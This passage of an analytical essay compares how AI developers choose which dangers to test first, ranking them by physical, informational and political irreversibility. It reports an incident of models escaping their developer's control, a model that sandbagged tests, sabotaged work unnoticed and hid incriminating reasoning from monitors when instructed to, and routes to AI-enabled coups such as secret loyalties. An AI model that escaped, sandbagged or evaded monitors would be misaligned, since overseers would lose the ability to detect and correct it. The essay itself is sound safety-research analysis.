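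Monitoring after release is probably the right main defence against some harms. An influence operation depends on how people use a model, which a laboratory test may not reveal, and investigators can close the accounts when they find it. But monitoring is a good main defence only if someone can still repair the damage once monitors notice it. It would come too late if an election had already given the winners control of the courts. It also works only while people use the model through OpenAI's own services. A company can both test a model before release and monitor it afterwards, as OpenAI does for biological weapons.

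OpenAI's definition of loss of control is broader than Meta's. It covers people's inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including cases where a model evades its developer's controls, and it does not require the loss to be lasting. The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 fits this definition but not Meta's, because people regained control. Under Meta's definition, a company could have several such escapes and still truthfully report that it had never had a loss of control. OpenAI's definition is better for recording warnings of a lasting loss of control, while Meta's is better for identifying the loss itself.

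### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and later changes

Other leading developers put severity first. Google DeepMind (2025) says that its Frontier Safety Framework is designed "to address risks in proportion to their severity", with the strictest measures for the most critical threats. In April 2026 it added another set of capability levels to track in some domains. Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy to address catastrophic risks, a term that also describes how severe a harm would be. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which recommends, but does not require, that its members use its four features, including irreversibility, to analyse newly identified risks.

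Ranking harms by severity avoids the argument over "or" and lets slow harms qualify as easily as fast ones. But the company still has to decide whether permanence makes a harm more severe. If it counts only deaths and financial losses, it will miss a bloodless takeover, as OpenAI's definition of severe harm does.

OpenAI still uses its 2025 framework. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack, making it the first model the company had rated Critical in any category. Engineers can repair many of the harms from cyberattacks, so these harms qualify under the framework mainly because they are sudden.

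The framework may soon change. When OpenAI slowed its training in August, it said that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as after release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, the company said that it was also working on rules for the safety documents it wants to require before large training runs continue. Neither announcement included new criteria for choosing which dangers to track, and the safety announcements listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page up to 9 November include no new version of the framework.

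## How each kind changes which domains are tested first

Biological misuse, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, concentration of power and loss of control can all lead to irreversible harm, but in different ways. The tests available for them vary widely in quality, and the best ones are not always for the most permanent harms.

### Biological misuse

The harm from an engineered disease is physically irreversible because people die, and informationally irreversible because the method for making the disease may spread long before anyone falls ill. An epidemic might also give a government an excuse to seize emergency powers, but most of the danger does not depend on that.

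Anthropic and OpenAI both use a lower threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new weapons. Anthropic calls these CB-1 and CB-2. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, then its most capable model, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were removed. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. It judged that the model could not yet replace the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons.

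OpenAI rates its GPT-6 Astra model "High", the lower of its two thresholds, in biology and chemistry. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model's scores on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated the scores with every refusal counted as correct.

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Expert benchmark |
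|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting errors in published procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra beat the expert benchmark on two tests however OpenAI counted refusals, and on a third only if refusals counted as correct. Counting them as correct is cautious because an attacker might get past the refusals. But OpenAI thinks two of the tests may be close to no longer distinguishing between strong models. The trial by Hong and colleagues also showed that written tests are an uncertain guide to what a beginner could do in a laboratory, and OpenAI accepts that laboratory studies may change its conclusion.

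The four tests for OpenAI's higher threshold, "Critical", are newer and less settled. In them, a model makes predictions that would be useful in designing a germ, such as how changes to a protein affect what it does. Astra fell short of the pass mark on all four. The pass marks are provisional, and OpenAI says they are difficult to set. It used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set three of them. OpenAI is also retiring an older test in which the model had to pick the one protein out of five that would bind to a target. Some earlier versions of Astra had inferred from the name of a setting in the test's software that there was only one right answer.

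None of these tests measures how far a dangerous method would spread, which depends largely on whether the company publishes the model's weights.

### Cyberattack

Most damage from a cyberattack can be repaired, apart from deaths during an outage and stolen data that nobody can get back. An attacker could also help entrench a government by spying on its opponents or tampering with the electoral roll.

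Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattack if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out such abilities in Astra. By 18 August OpenAI was applying its strictest security rules to all work on the model, and in September it confirmed the Critical rating.

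The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and some standard tools, then left it to work alone. After 29 hours, it had found a way to run its own code outside the protective barrier of a widely used web browser. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, which took another 12 hours.

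Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous model solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven top-grade challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These failures suggest that Astra's abilities have limits, but they don't cancel out the attacks that succeeded. OpenAI was right to choose the higher rating.

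Cyberattack has some of the most conclusive tests of any domain, although much of the harm is repairable. A tester can attack a real browser in a laboratory without hurting anyone, and a computer can check whether the attack worked, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test with a new germ.

### Harmful manipulation

The dispute over OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its tracked risk categories showed that manipulation does irreversible harm mainly through what people do while persuaded, such as electing a government that nobody can then remove. The risk depends on how strongly a model can persuade, how long the effect lasts and how many people it reaches.

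In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared leading AI models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for weeks. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

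The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can supply. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims.

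In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, more than three times as much as a conversation with a canvasser did.

Most of the effect on opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. They also offered the charity participants a new chance to donate after about four and a half months, and found no remaining effect from either AI or the canvassers.

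These participants had agreed to sit through a persuasive conversation, which people rarely do in ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion without that agreement. In the study, 3,160 American voters used a purpose-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

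The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The difference was probably mainly because the covert chatbot had so few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks it had mentioned basic income to only a third of its users. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40 per cent of users still never saw it mentioned.

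Velez and colleagues measured the 21-point effect immediately after the conversation, so that result doesn't show how long such a change lasts. They have better evidence on duration from a side experiment, in which they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it. About 60 per cent of the initial effect remained three weeks later.

The two studies suggest that persuasion by AI can last for weeks, which is long enough to affect an election, but mostly wears off within months. If a campaign got one voter in twenty, just before a referendum, to have a conversation as persuasive as the open one, and the effect lasted until the vote, overall support would shift by about 1 percentage point. That could decide a very close referendum, but few others.

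These experiments show that testers can measure persuasiveness before release, since Hackenburg and colleagues did so for six models. They also support part of OpenAI's case for relying mainly on monitoring after release, because testers can learn little from a laboratory score about how many people will have such conversations.

### Concentration of power

Concentration of power is the clearest case of political irreversibility, though it can also lead to deaths.

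Political irreversibility has no category of its own among the four risks in OpenAI's governance framework or the three main areas in Meta's. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons, according to Mowshowitz's commentary. Companies run tests for other purposes that cover parts of the danger. These tests are easiest to judge against the three routes to an AI-enabled coup that Davidson and colleagues described.

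One way a head of state could seize power is by ordering AI systems to do something illegal and having them obey. Meta has promised to publish a description of how its models should behave, and then to test whether they follow it. The description will require models to accept being shut down and not to seek power by coercion. A model could pass those tests and still help a president to seize power, because the tests concern the model's own goals. A tester could fill this gap without much effort by asking a model to help with a range of fictional coups and counting how often it refuses. However, the result would be little guide to the behavior of a version that a company had adapted for an army.

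Another route is a secret loyalty that an insider trains into a model. OpenAI has six tasks that test whether its models can find bad behaviour in other models, or faults in their training, without being told what to look for. Testers might adapt these tasks to search for secret loyalties. But the people who planted the loyalty would try to conceal it, and might be in charge of the search.

The last route is exclusive use of the most capable models. No test of a model can detect this, because it depends on who has access. Outsiders would need to know how far a company's internal models are ahead of the ones it sells, and who inside the company can use the internal models without supervision.

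### Loss of control

A lasting loss of control would be politically irreversible and could end in mass death or extinction. Informational irreversibility matters less here, because even if a model had copied itself widely, people might still contain it by cutting off its access to electricity and computing.

The published tests of Astra look at both what the model tends to do and what it could do if it tried. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as for the previous model. The results on capability were more worrying. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. It was also less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

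The second tier of OpenAI's provisional scale for loss of control describes a model that can "reliably evade detection". A model that evades detection only sometimes may not reach that tier, but a company that depends on monitoring has a smaller safety margin as this ability grows. A good result on the first kind of test is also less reassuring if the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

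OpenAI tests separately for AI self-improvement. The model Astra solved 32 of 41 problems from the company's research that had taken experienced employees hours or days. This score was below the threshold for a High rating, and OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached that level overall.

OpenAI also tries to keep any loss of control short enough to reverse. Its monitoring system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. An hour is quick enough to stop many escapes, but only if the system detects the activity, which Astra could sometimes prevent.

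### A scoring example

Suppose a testing team scores each domain for each kind of irreversibility, from 0 (little or none) to 3 (central to the danger). The scores here are invented.

| Domain | Physical | Informational | Political | Sum | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Cyberattack | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
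| Concentration of power | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Loss of control | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

The team's order of testing depends on which column it uses.

| Domain | Rank by physical score | Rank by informational score | Rank by political score | Rank by sum | Rank by highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Joint 1st | 1st | 5th | 2nd | Joint 1st |
| Cyberattack | 3rd | Joint 2nd | 4th | Joint 3rd | Joint 4th |
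| Harmful manipulation | 5th | Joint 4th | 3rd | 5th | Joint 4th |
| Concentration of power | 4th | Joint 4th | Joint 1st | Joint 3rd | Joint 1st |
| Loss of control | Joint 1st | Joint 2nd | Joint 1st | 1st | Joint 1st |

Biology's rank changes the most. Biology is joint first if the team counts only physical irreversibility, last if the team counts only political irreversibility, and second if the team adds the scores for all three kinds. Concentration of power is joint third by total score but joint first if the team ranks each domain by its highest score, because adding scores favours domains that involve several kinds of irreversibility. Loss of control never ranks below joint second.

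Small changes to the scores can alter some of these ranks. For example, someone could hide a loyalty in a model and then publish its weights, which would justify an informational score of 1 for concentration of power and put it ahead of cyberattack by total score. Adding the scores also assumes a 3 for lost lives is worth the same as a 3 for lost political control, and nothing in the example supports that.

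The example leaves out probability. If the team multiplied each sum by the chance of the harm, manipulation would rank above biology once it was more than three times as likely. The example also leaves out scale, so a germ that killed a thousand people and one that killed a billion could both get a physical score of 3.

The scores also don't show how well a test can measure the danger. Cyberattack never ranks first in the example, but a team might reasonably test it early because a few days of work can give a clear answer. Concentration of power might rank first and still get little testing, because part of the danger depends on who controls the model. The team would then have to spend its money on finding out who controls the model, or on designing better tests.

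## Which kind of irreversibility should count

A testing team that ranks biology first by one column of scores and last by another needs a reason to prefer one. It could count only harms that are irreversible in principle, or give equal weight to harms that are irreversible only in practice. It could rank the loss of people's ability to correct mistakes above all other harms. Or it could stop sorting harms into reversible and irreversible, and treat irreversibility as part of a harm's severity.

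### Counting only what nobody could ever undo

The case for this strict rule, which counts only harms that are irreversible in principle, has three premises:

1. The companies that apply a priority rule have an interest in the result, so the rule should leave them little room for interpretation.
2. Practical irreversibility leaves a lot of room, because someone has to choose whose efforts, budget and deadline count.
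3. Irreversibility in principle requires none of those choices.

OpenAI decided to track AI self-improvement but stop tracking persuasion, even though a company can slow its research down just as voters can change their minds. This gives some support to the worry about interpretation.

People also call things permanent too easily. In 1980, communist rule in Poland might have seemed irreversible after more than thirty years, but it ended in 1989. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a failure to recover by an arbitrary date does not show that a loss is permanent. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why the realistic ways of restoring what was lost would remain unavailable.

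Khan and Prithula add the moral argument that irreversible harm "cannot be offset" and that rational people agreeing on fair rules would reject any system that permits it. That is too strong. Roads and surgery cause deaths every year, and most people accept both because the benefits are large and the risk to each person is small.

The strict rule is too narrow because it excludes leaked weapon methods and lasting dictatorships, which people could in theory reverse. Yet it includes every fatal accident, so developers would also have to set a minimum size of harm, which would give them back some of the discretion the rule was supposed to remove.

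A defender can reply that leaks and dictatorships still count through the deaths they cause. That covers an attack that uses the leaked method and a regime that murders its opponents, but not a regime that imprisons people and controls what they read but kills few of them. Counting the years its subjects lose would include that regime, but it would also make every harm irreversible, because nobody can get back even a wasted afternoon.

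The argument supports the standard that a developer calling a harm permanent should be able to explain why nobody could recover from it. But it doesn't show that harms that fall short of this standard deserve less testing.

### Counting a remedy that nobody will apply as no remedy

The case for counting practical irreversibility equally is that irreversibility matters because people stay harmed, and they stay harmed whether a remedy is impossible or just never comes. For example, someone who stays blind because nobody will ever pay for an operation is as blind as someone whose condition no surgeon can treat.

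Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, base their approach to AI safety on a broad definition of this sort. They think developers should focus on controlling irreversible decisions, because nobody can prove that an advanced model will always behave correctly. They define an irreversible decision as one with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. Their examples include using military force, shutting down critical infrastructure and releasing code that spreads by itself.

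A definition this broad covers almost every large technical change, including good ones such as electricity. If nearly every important change counts as irreversible, the label can't help a developer decide what to test first.

Only harmful changes should count, which excludes electricity. But as Collingridge pointed out, people often have to decide before they know whether a change will be harmful. Option value gives them a reason to wait, as *Metis AI* (2026) argues, but waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If a new model would help doctors save 10,000 lives a year, a six-month delay would lead to about 5,000 more deaths.

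The claim that practical irreversibility should count *equally* is the weaker part of the position, because a harm that is only practically irreversible may still end when circumstances change. If an entrenched government has a 5 per cent chance of falling each year, it will last about twenty years on average, and its chance of lasting more than fifty is only about 8 per cent. Deaths cannot be reversed, so a testing team should count practically irreversible harms but allow for possible recovery when it compares them with deaths.

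### Putting the ability to correct mistakes first

Another view gives priority to one particular harm, damage to people's ability to notice mistakes and make someone correct them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Societies recover from most mistakes because people notice them, complain and force a change.
2. Some harms weaken that ability, for example by silencing critics or leaving nobody who can check an AI system's work.
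3. Later mistakes then last longer, including ones that people would once have corrected quickly.
4. Preventing the loss of that ability therefore protects people against many other harms at once.

Suppose a government makes one serious mistake a year, and each mistake does 10 units of harm annually until someone corrects it. Each mistake does 20 units of harm in total if correction takes two years, and 200 if it takes twenty. A change that slows correction from two years to twenty may hurt nobody on the day it happens, but it makes every later mistake ten times as harmful.

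Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that the erosion of this ability may be the most consequential AI safety failure, worse than any single catastrophic output. They point out that organisations rarely adopt a system widely if it looks broken. A system that is right often enough for people to stop checking it may be more dangerous, because it makes mistakes and also weakens the means of catching them. Their article organises existing research and doesn't estimate how often this happens.

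Critics can fairly call the position speculative and hard to test. Nobody has shown that AI has made a whole society permanently worse at correcting itself, and by one count countries have reversed about half of past declines in democracy.

But parts of the claim are measurable. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest planting known errors among the cases that human reviewers check and counting how many they catch. If a benefits office plants 100 errors every January, and its reviewers catch 80 one year and 45 the next, the office has good evidence that its checks are getting weaker. It could also measure how long it takes to detect and recover from failures, and what share of wrong outputs someone corrects before anyone acts on them. Some measures are ambiguous. If officials approve nearly all of an AI system's decisions unchanged, the system may be very good, or the officials may not be checking them.

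Tran describes evidence that an institution can still change course. An investigator could trace a well-founded complaint to a named decision-maker, a reasoned response and, where justified, a change in the contract or in how staff use the system. A government could keep the system and still pass this test, provided it gave its reasons and could still revise the decision. It would fail if its advisory panel's findings never reached whoever controls the contract, even if the panel was excellent.

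These measures address only part of the criticism, because they can show that an office is getting worse at correcting mistakes but not that a country would never recover.

It also matters who can correct mistakes, and the ability most worth protecting is that of the people who suffer from them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which concerns AI systems that accept changes to their goals, warns that someone could exploit this openness to make a socially beneficial system serve private ends. Similarly, a president who gains the power to overrule judges can reverse more decisions than before, including good ones.

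Political irreversibility can't always come first. A strict priority would put a small loss of judicial independence ahead of an epidemic that killed ten million people but left the courts, the press and elections intact. Extinction would still rank at the top, since it leaves nobody to correct anything. Developers should count the later harm that follows when people lose the ability to correct mistakes, but they should also consider the size of the harms they are comparing.

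### Treating irreversibility as a matter of degree

People can recover almost everything from some harms and almost nothing from others, with no natural break in between. If what matters is the part they cannot recover, irreversibility should change how much weight a harm gets, and should not act as a gate that a harm either passes or fails. A simple formula expresses this:

unrecoverable loss = severity × (1 − share recoverable within a set time and cost)

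Suppose one harm has a severity of 100 and people can recover 5 per cent of the loss. The unrecoverable loss is 100 × 0.95 = 95. A second harm has a severity of 200, but people can recover 80 per cent of the loss, which leaves 200 × 0.20 = 40. A team that ranked harms by unrecoverable loss would start with the first, even though the second is twice as severe.

A gate can give much worse results. Suppose a framework covers only harms of which people can recover less than 10 per cent. It would include the harm with a severity of 100 but exclude one with a severity of 1,000 of which people can recover 20 per cent, even though the excluded harm would leave a loss of 800.

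In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the US Federal Reserve use nearly the same formula for AI agents, systems that take actions such as making payments. They calculate the recoverable share by multiplying the chance of detecting the harm in time by the chance of then repairing it. If a bank detects 90 per cent of bad transfers in time and can reverse half of those, the recoverable share is 45 per cent.

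Nagaraj and Lee also explain that average figures can mislead because an attacker may make a harm both larger and harder to detect. Suppose half of all attacks have a severity of 100 and a recoverable share of 90 per cent, while the other half have a severity of 300 and a recoverable share of 10 per cent. The average unrecoverable loss is 140, but multiplying the average severity (200) by the average unrecoverable share (50 per cent) gives only 100. In their simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the figure they got by multiplying averages.

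The ranking also depends on the deadline for recovery. If people could recover only 30 per cent of the larger harm by an earlier deadline, its unrecoverable loss would rise from 40 to 140 and it would rank first again. A developer could therefore get the ranking it wanted by adjusting the deadline, unless it had to set the deadline before seeing any results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar order in established risk management, where organisations set their criteria for judging risks at the planning stage, before they analyse any.

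The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes a similar approach without numbers. It judges a harm's potential consequences by reach, duration and reversibility, and judges urgency separately. It recommends testing before release for urgent harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, and long-term monitoring and timely adjustment for widespread harms that build up gradually. Monitoring and adjustment suit gradual job losses better than gradual entrenchment, because people watching a government entrench itself may lose the power to make adjustments.

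### The lack of a common scale

The formula needs a severity score for every harm, but deaths and damaged institutions have no common scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, when they asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds. Their highest level of severity included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Taken literally, this equates each death with about $100,000 in losses, but American regulators commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million.

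Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the entries at each level may not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths. The experts placed the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks. This is some evidence for including it on a list of priorities, but its exact rank depends on how the experts interpreted the scale.

Nagaraj and Lee reject all exchange rates between kinds of harm, because setting one "hides a value judgement inside a constant". They also defend absolute limits on some actions. If every harm is measured on the same scale as benefits, a large enough benefit can justify any harm, so a developer that wants to rule out an action completely needs a rule that no benefit can override.

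A defender of the formula can reply that developers already compare these harms whenever they divide a testing budget. A team that spends ten times as much on biology as on concentration of power has judged their relative importance, even if nobody wrote it down. The team can at least find out how much its ranking depends on the number of deaths it considers as bad as authoritarian lock-in. Suppose an epidemic that kills a million people is twenty times as likely as lock-in. The epidemic ranks first if that number is below 20 million, and lock-in ranks first if it is above. Saeri and colleagues' caution suggests a range from one million to 100 million, which supports either ranking.

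The case for treating irreversibility as a matter of degree is strong when a team compares similar harms, such as two cyberattacks. When the team compares an epidemic with a dictatorship, the formula can show which value judgement the ranking depends on, but people still have to make that judgement.

### Why review and repair may not replace prevention

Nagaraj and Lee also prove a result about how developers should respond to a harm they know is irreversible. They consider three ways to control an AI agent. Reviewers can look for harmful actions and block them, staff can limit or reverse the damage, or the developer can make an action impossible, for example by never giving the agent permission to take it. Nagaraj and Lee measure risk by the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of the agent's sessions.

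In their illustrative example, a disaster that costs at least $50,000 occurs in just under 0.6 per cent of sessions. Disasters therefore make up nearly 60 per cent of the worst 1 per cent of sessions, so the average loss in that group is at least about $30,000, while the company's limit for that average is $2,500. Even if review and repair eliminated every other loss, the company would still be far over its limit, so it needs some prevention. A designer can do this calculation before anyone builds the agent.

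The theorem assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible action, and its conclusion follows almost by definition from that assumption. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if reviewers can block some of these actions, review becomes a partial substitute for prevention. In their simulation, the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of sessions is about $148,000 without any prevention, so reviewers would have to block roughly 98 per cent of the disasters to meet the limit. Whether they could do that depends on the system. A bank that holds every large transfer for a day gives its staff a real chance to stop a bad one, but an agent that can post files to a public website may leave no time for review.

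The result applies equally to physical harm, leaked data and any other loss that people can neither intercept nor repair. Nagaraj and Lee extend it to cases where many companies' agents run on the same underlying model. A fault in that model can affect all the agents at once, so spreading the work over more of them doesn't remove the risk.

Tools for repair are still worth having. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a way for agents that operate computers to clean up after a harmful action, based partly on 1,130 judgements about which recovery plans people preferred. It presents recovery as an addition to prevention, because some damage cannot be reversed, or can be repaired only with resources the agent lacks. It also warns that recovery tools could weaken the incentive to build safeguards.

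Shu and Wei propose three preventive limits. AI systems should have no authority to carry out irreversible decisions and no direct control of critical resources, such as weapons or large computing clusters. They should also need outside approval to expand their own permissions beyond a slow, fixed rate. Shu and Wei offer a proof that these limits would keep humans in control without anyone having to predict everything a model might do.

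The proposal is more convincing than the proof, because a limit on how fast permissions grow does not limit how large they eventually become. The proof also assumes that human approval remains a real check, although Shu and Wei expect the pressure for efficiency to turn oversight into a formality. An official who has ten seconds to approve each irreversible decision has formal authority, but the AI system makes most of the decisions.

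### Whether testing before release is the right tool

Even if developers agreed on which harms to prioritize, testing a model before release might not be the best way to prevent them. A test helps only if it can detect the danger and the result would change a decision.

Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous in biology and a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous in the hands of a government that wants to entrench itself. The biology test detects the danger 80 per cent of the time, and the developer then adds effective safeguards 90 per cent of the time, so the test prevents harm in 7.2 per cent of cases. The entrenchment test detects the danger only 20 per cent of the time, and the developer acts effectively on 30 per cent of those results, so the test prevents harm in 0.6 per cent of cases. If the tests cost the same, entrenchment would have to be twelve times as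 bad as the biological harm to justify the same spending on its test. The money might prevent more entrenchment if spent another way, so this is not a reason to neglect the problem.

Tests are also poor at finding rare failures. Suppose an agent takes an irreversible harmful action once in every million attempts, on average. A test of 10,000 attempts has a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing. After release, the chance of at least one such action in a million attempts would be about 63 per cent. Shu and Wei make the general point that many actions with a low individual risk can add up to a high total risk. Testers can improve their chances by looking for conditions that provoke the failure, but it may be easier to remove the agent's permission to take the action.

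Better information can make an irreversible outcome more likely. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (Kirk, 2026) models situations, such as sovereign default and regime collapse, in which people's beliefs can trigger a permanent failure. In an invented example, depositors think a bank has a 60 per cent chance of being sound, and will withdraw their money only if that figure falls below 50 per cent. The bank survives if they learn nothing more. But a perfect public test of its condition has a 40 per cent chance of producing bad news, and the resulting withdrawals would destroy a bank that might have recovered.

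Kirk's finding concerns public information in a situation already close to collapse. A developer that privately discovers a flaw in its model can fix it, whereas a crowd of depositors can only withdraw their money. The finding is therefore a reason to be careful about publishing some test results, but not to avoid testing.

Testing a model before release is a particularly poor way to assess the risk of entrenchment, because the danger may depend less on what the model can do than on who uses it and under what rules. A model that can sort a million messages by topic would get the same test score whether it was used to help a tax office answer its mail or to help a secret police force find protest organisers. The danger depends on whether the police need a warrant, whether a court can inspect the system and whether anyone can cancel the contract.

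Developers can address some of these conditions by choosing their customers, restricting how customers use the model and letting outsiders check who controls the most capable internal systems. Governments can require warrants and keep enough trained staff to work without the AI. Agencies that already use a model can plant errors to check whether their reviewers still catch them. These measures can all reduce the risk of entrenchment without changing the model's score on any test.

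Some political dangers depend on the model itself, such as a secret loyalty to an insider or a willingness to help with an illegal seizure of power. Tests for these are worth developing if someone would act on the results. If a company would sell its model to a repressive government whatever the test found, running the test would serve no purpose unless a regulator could use the result to block the sale.
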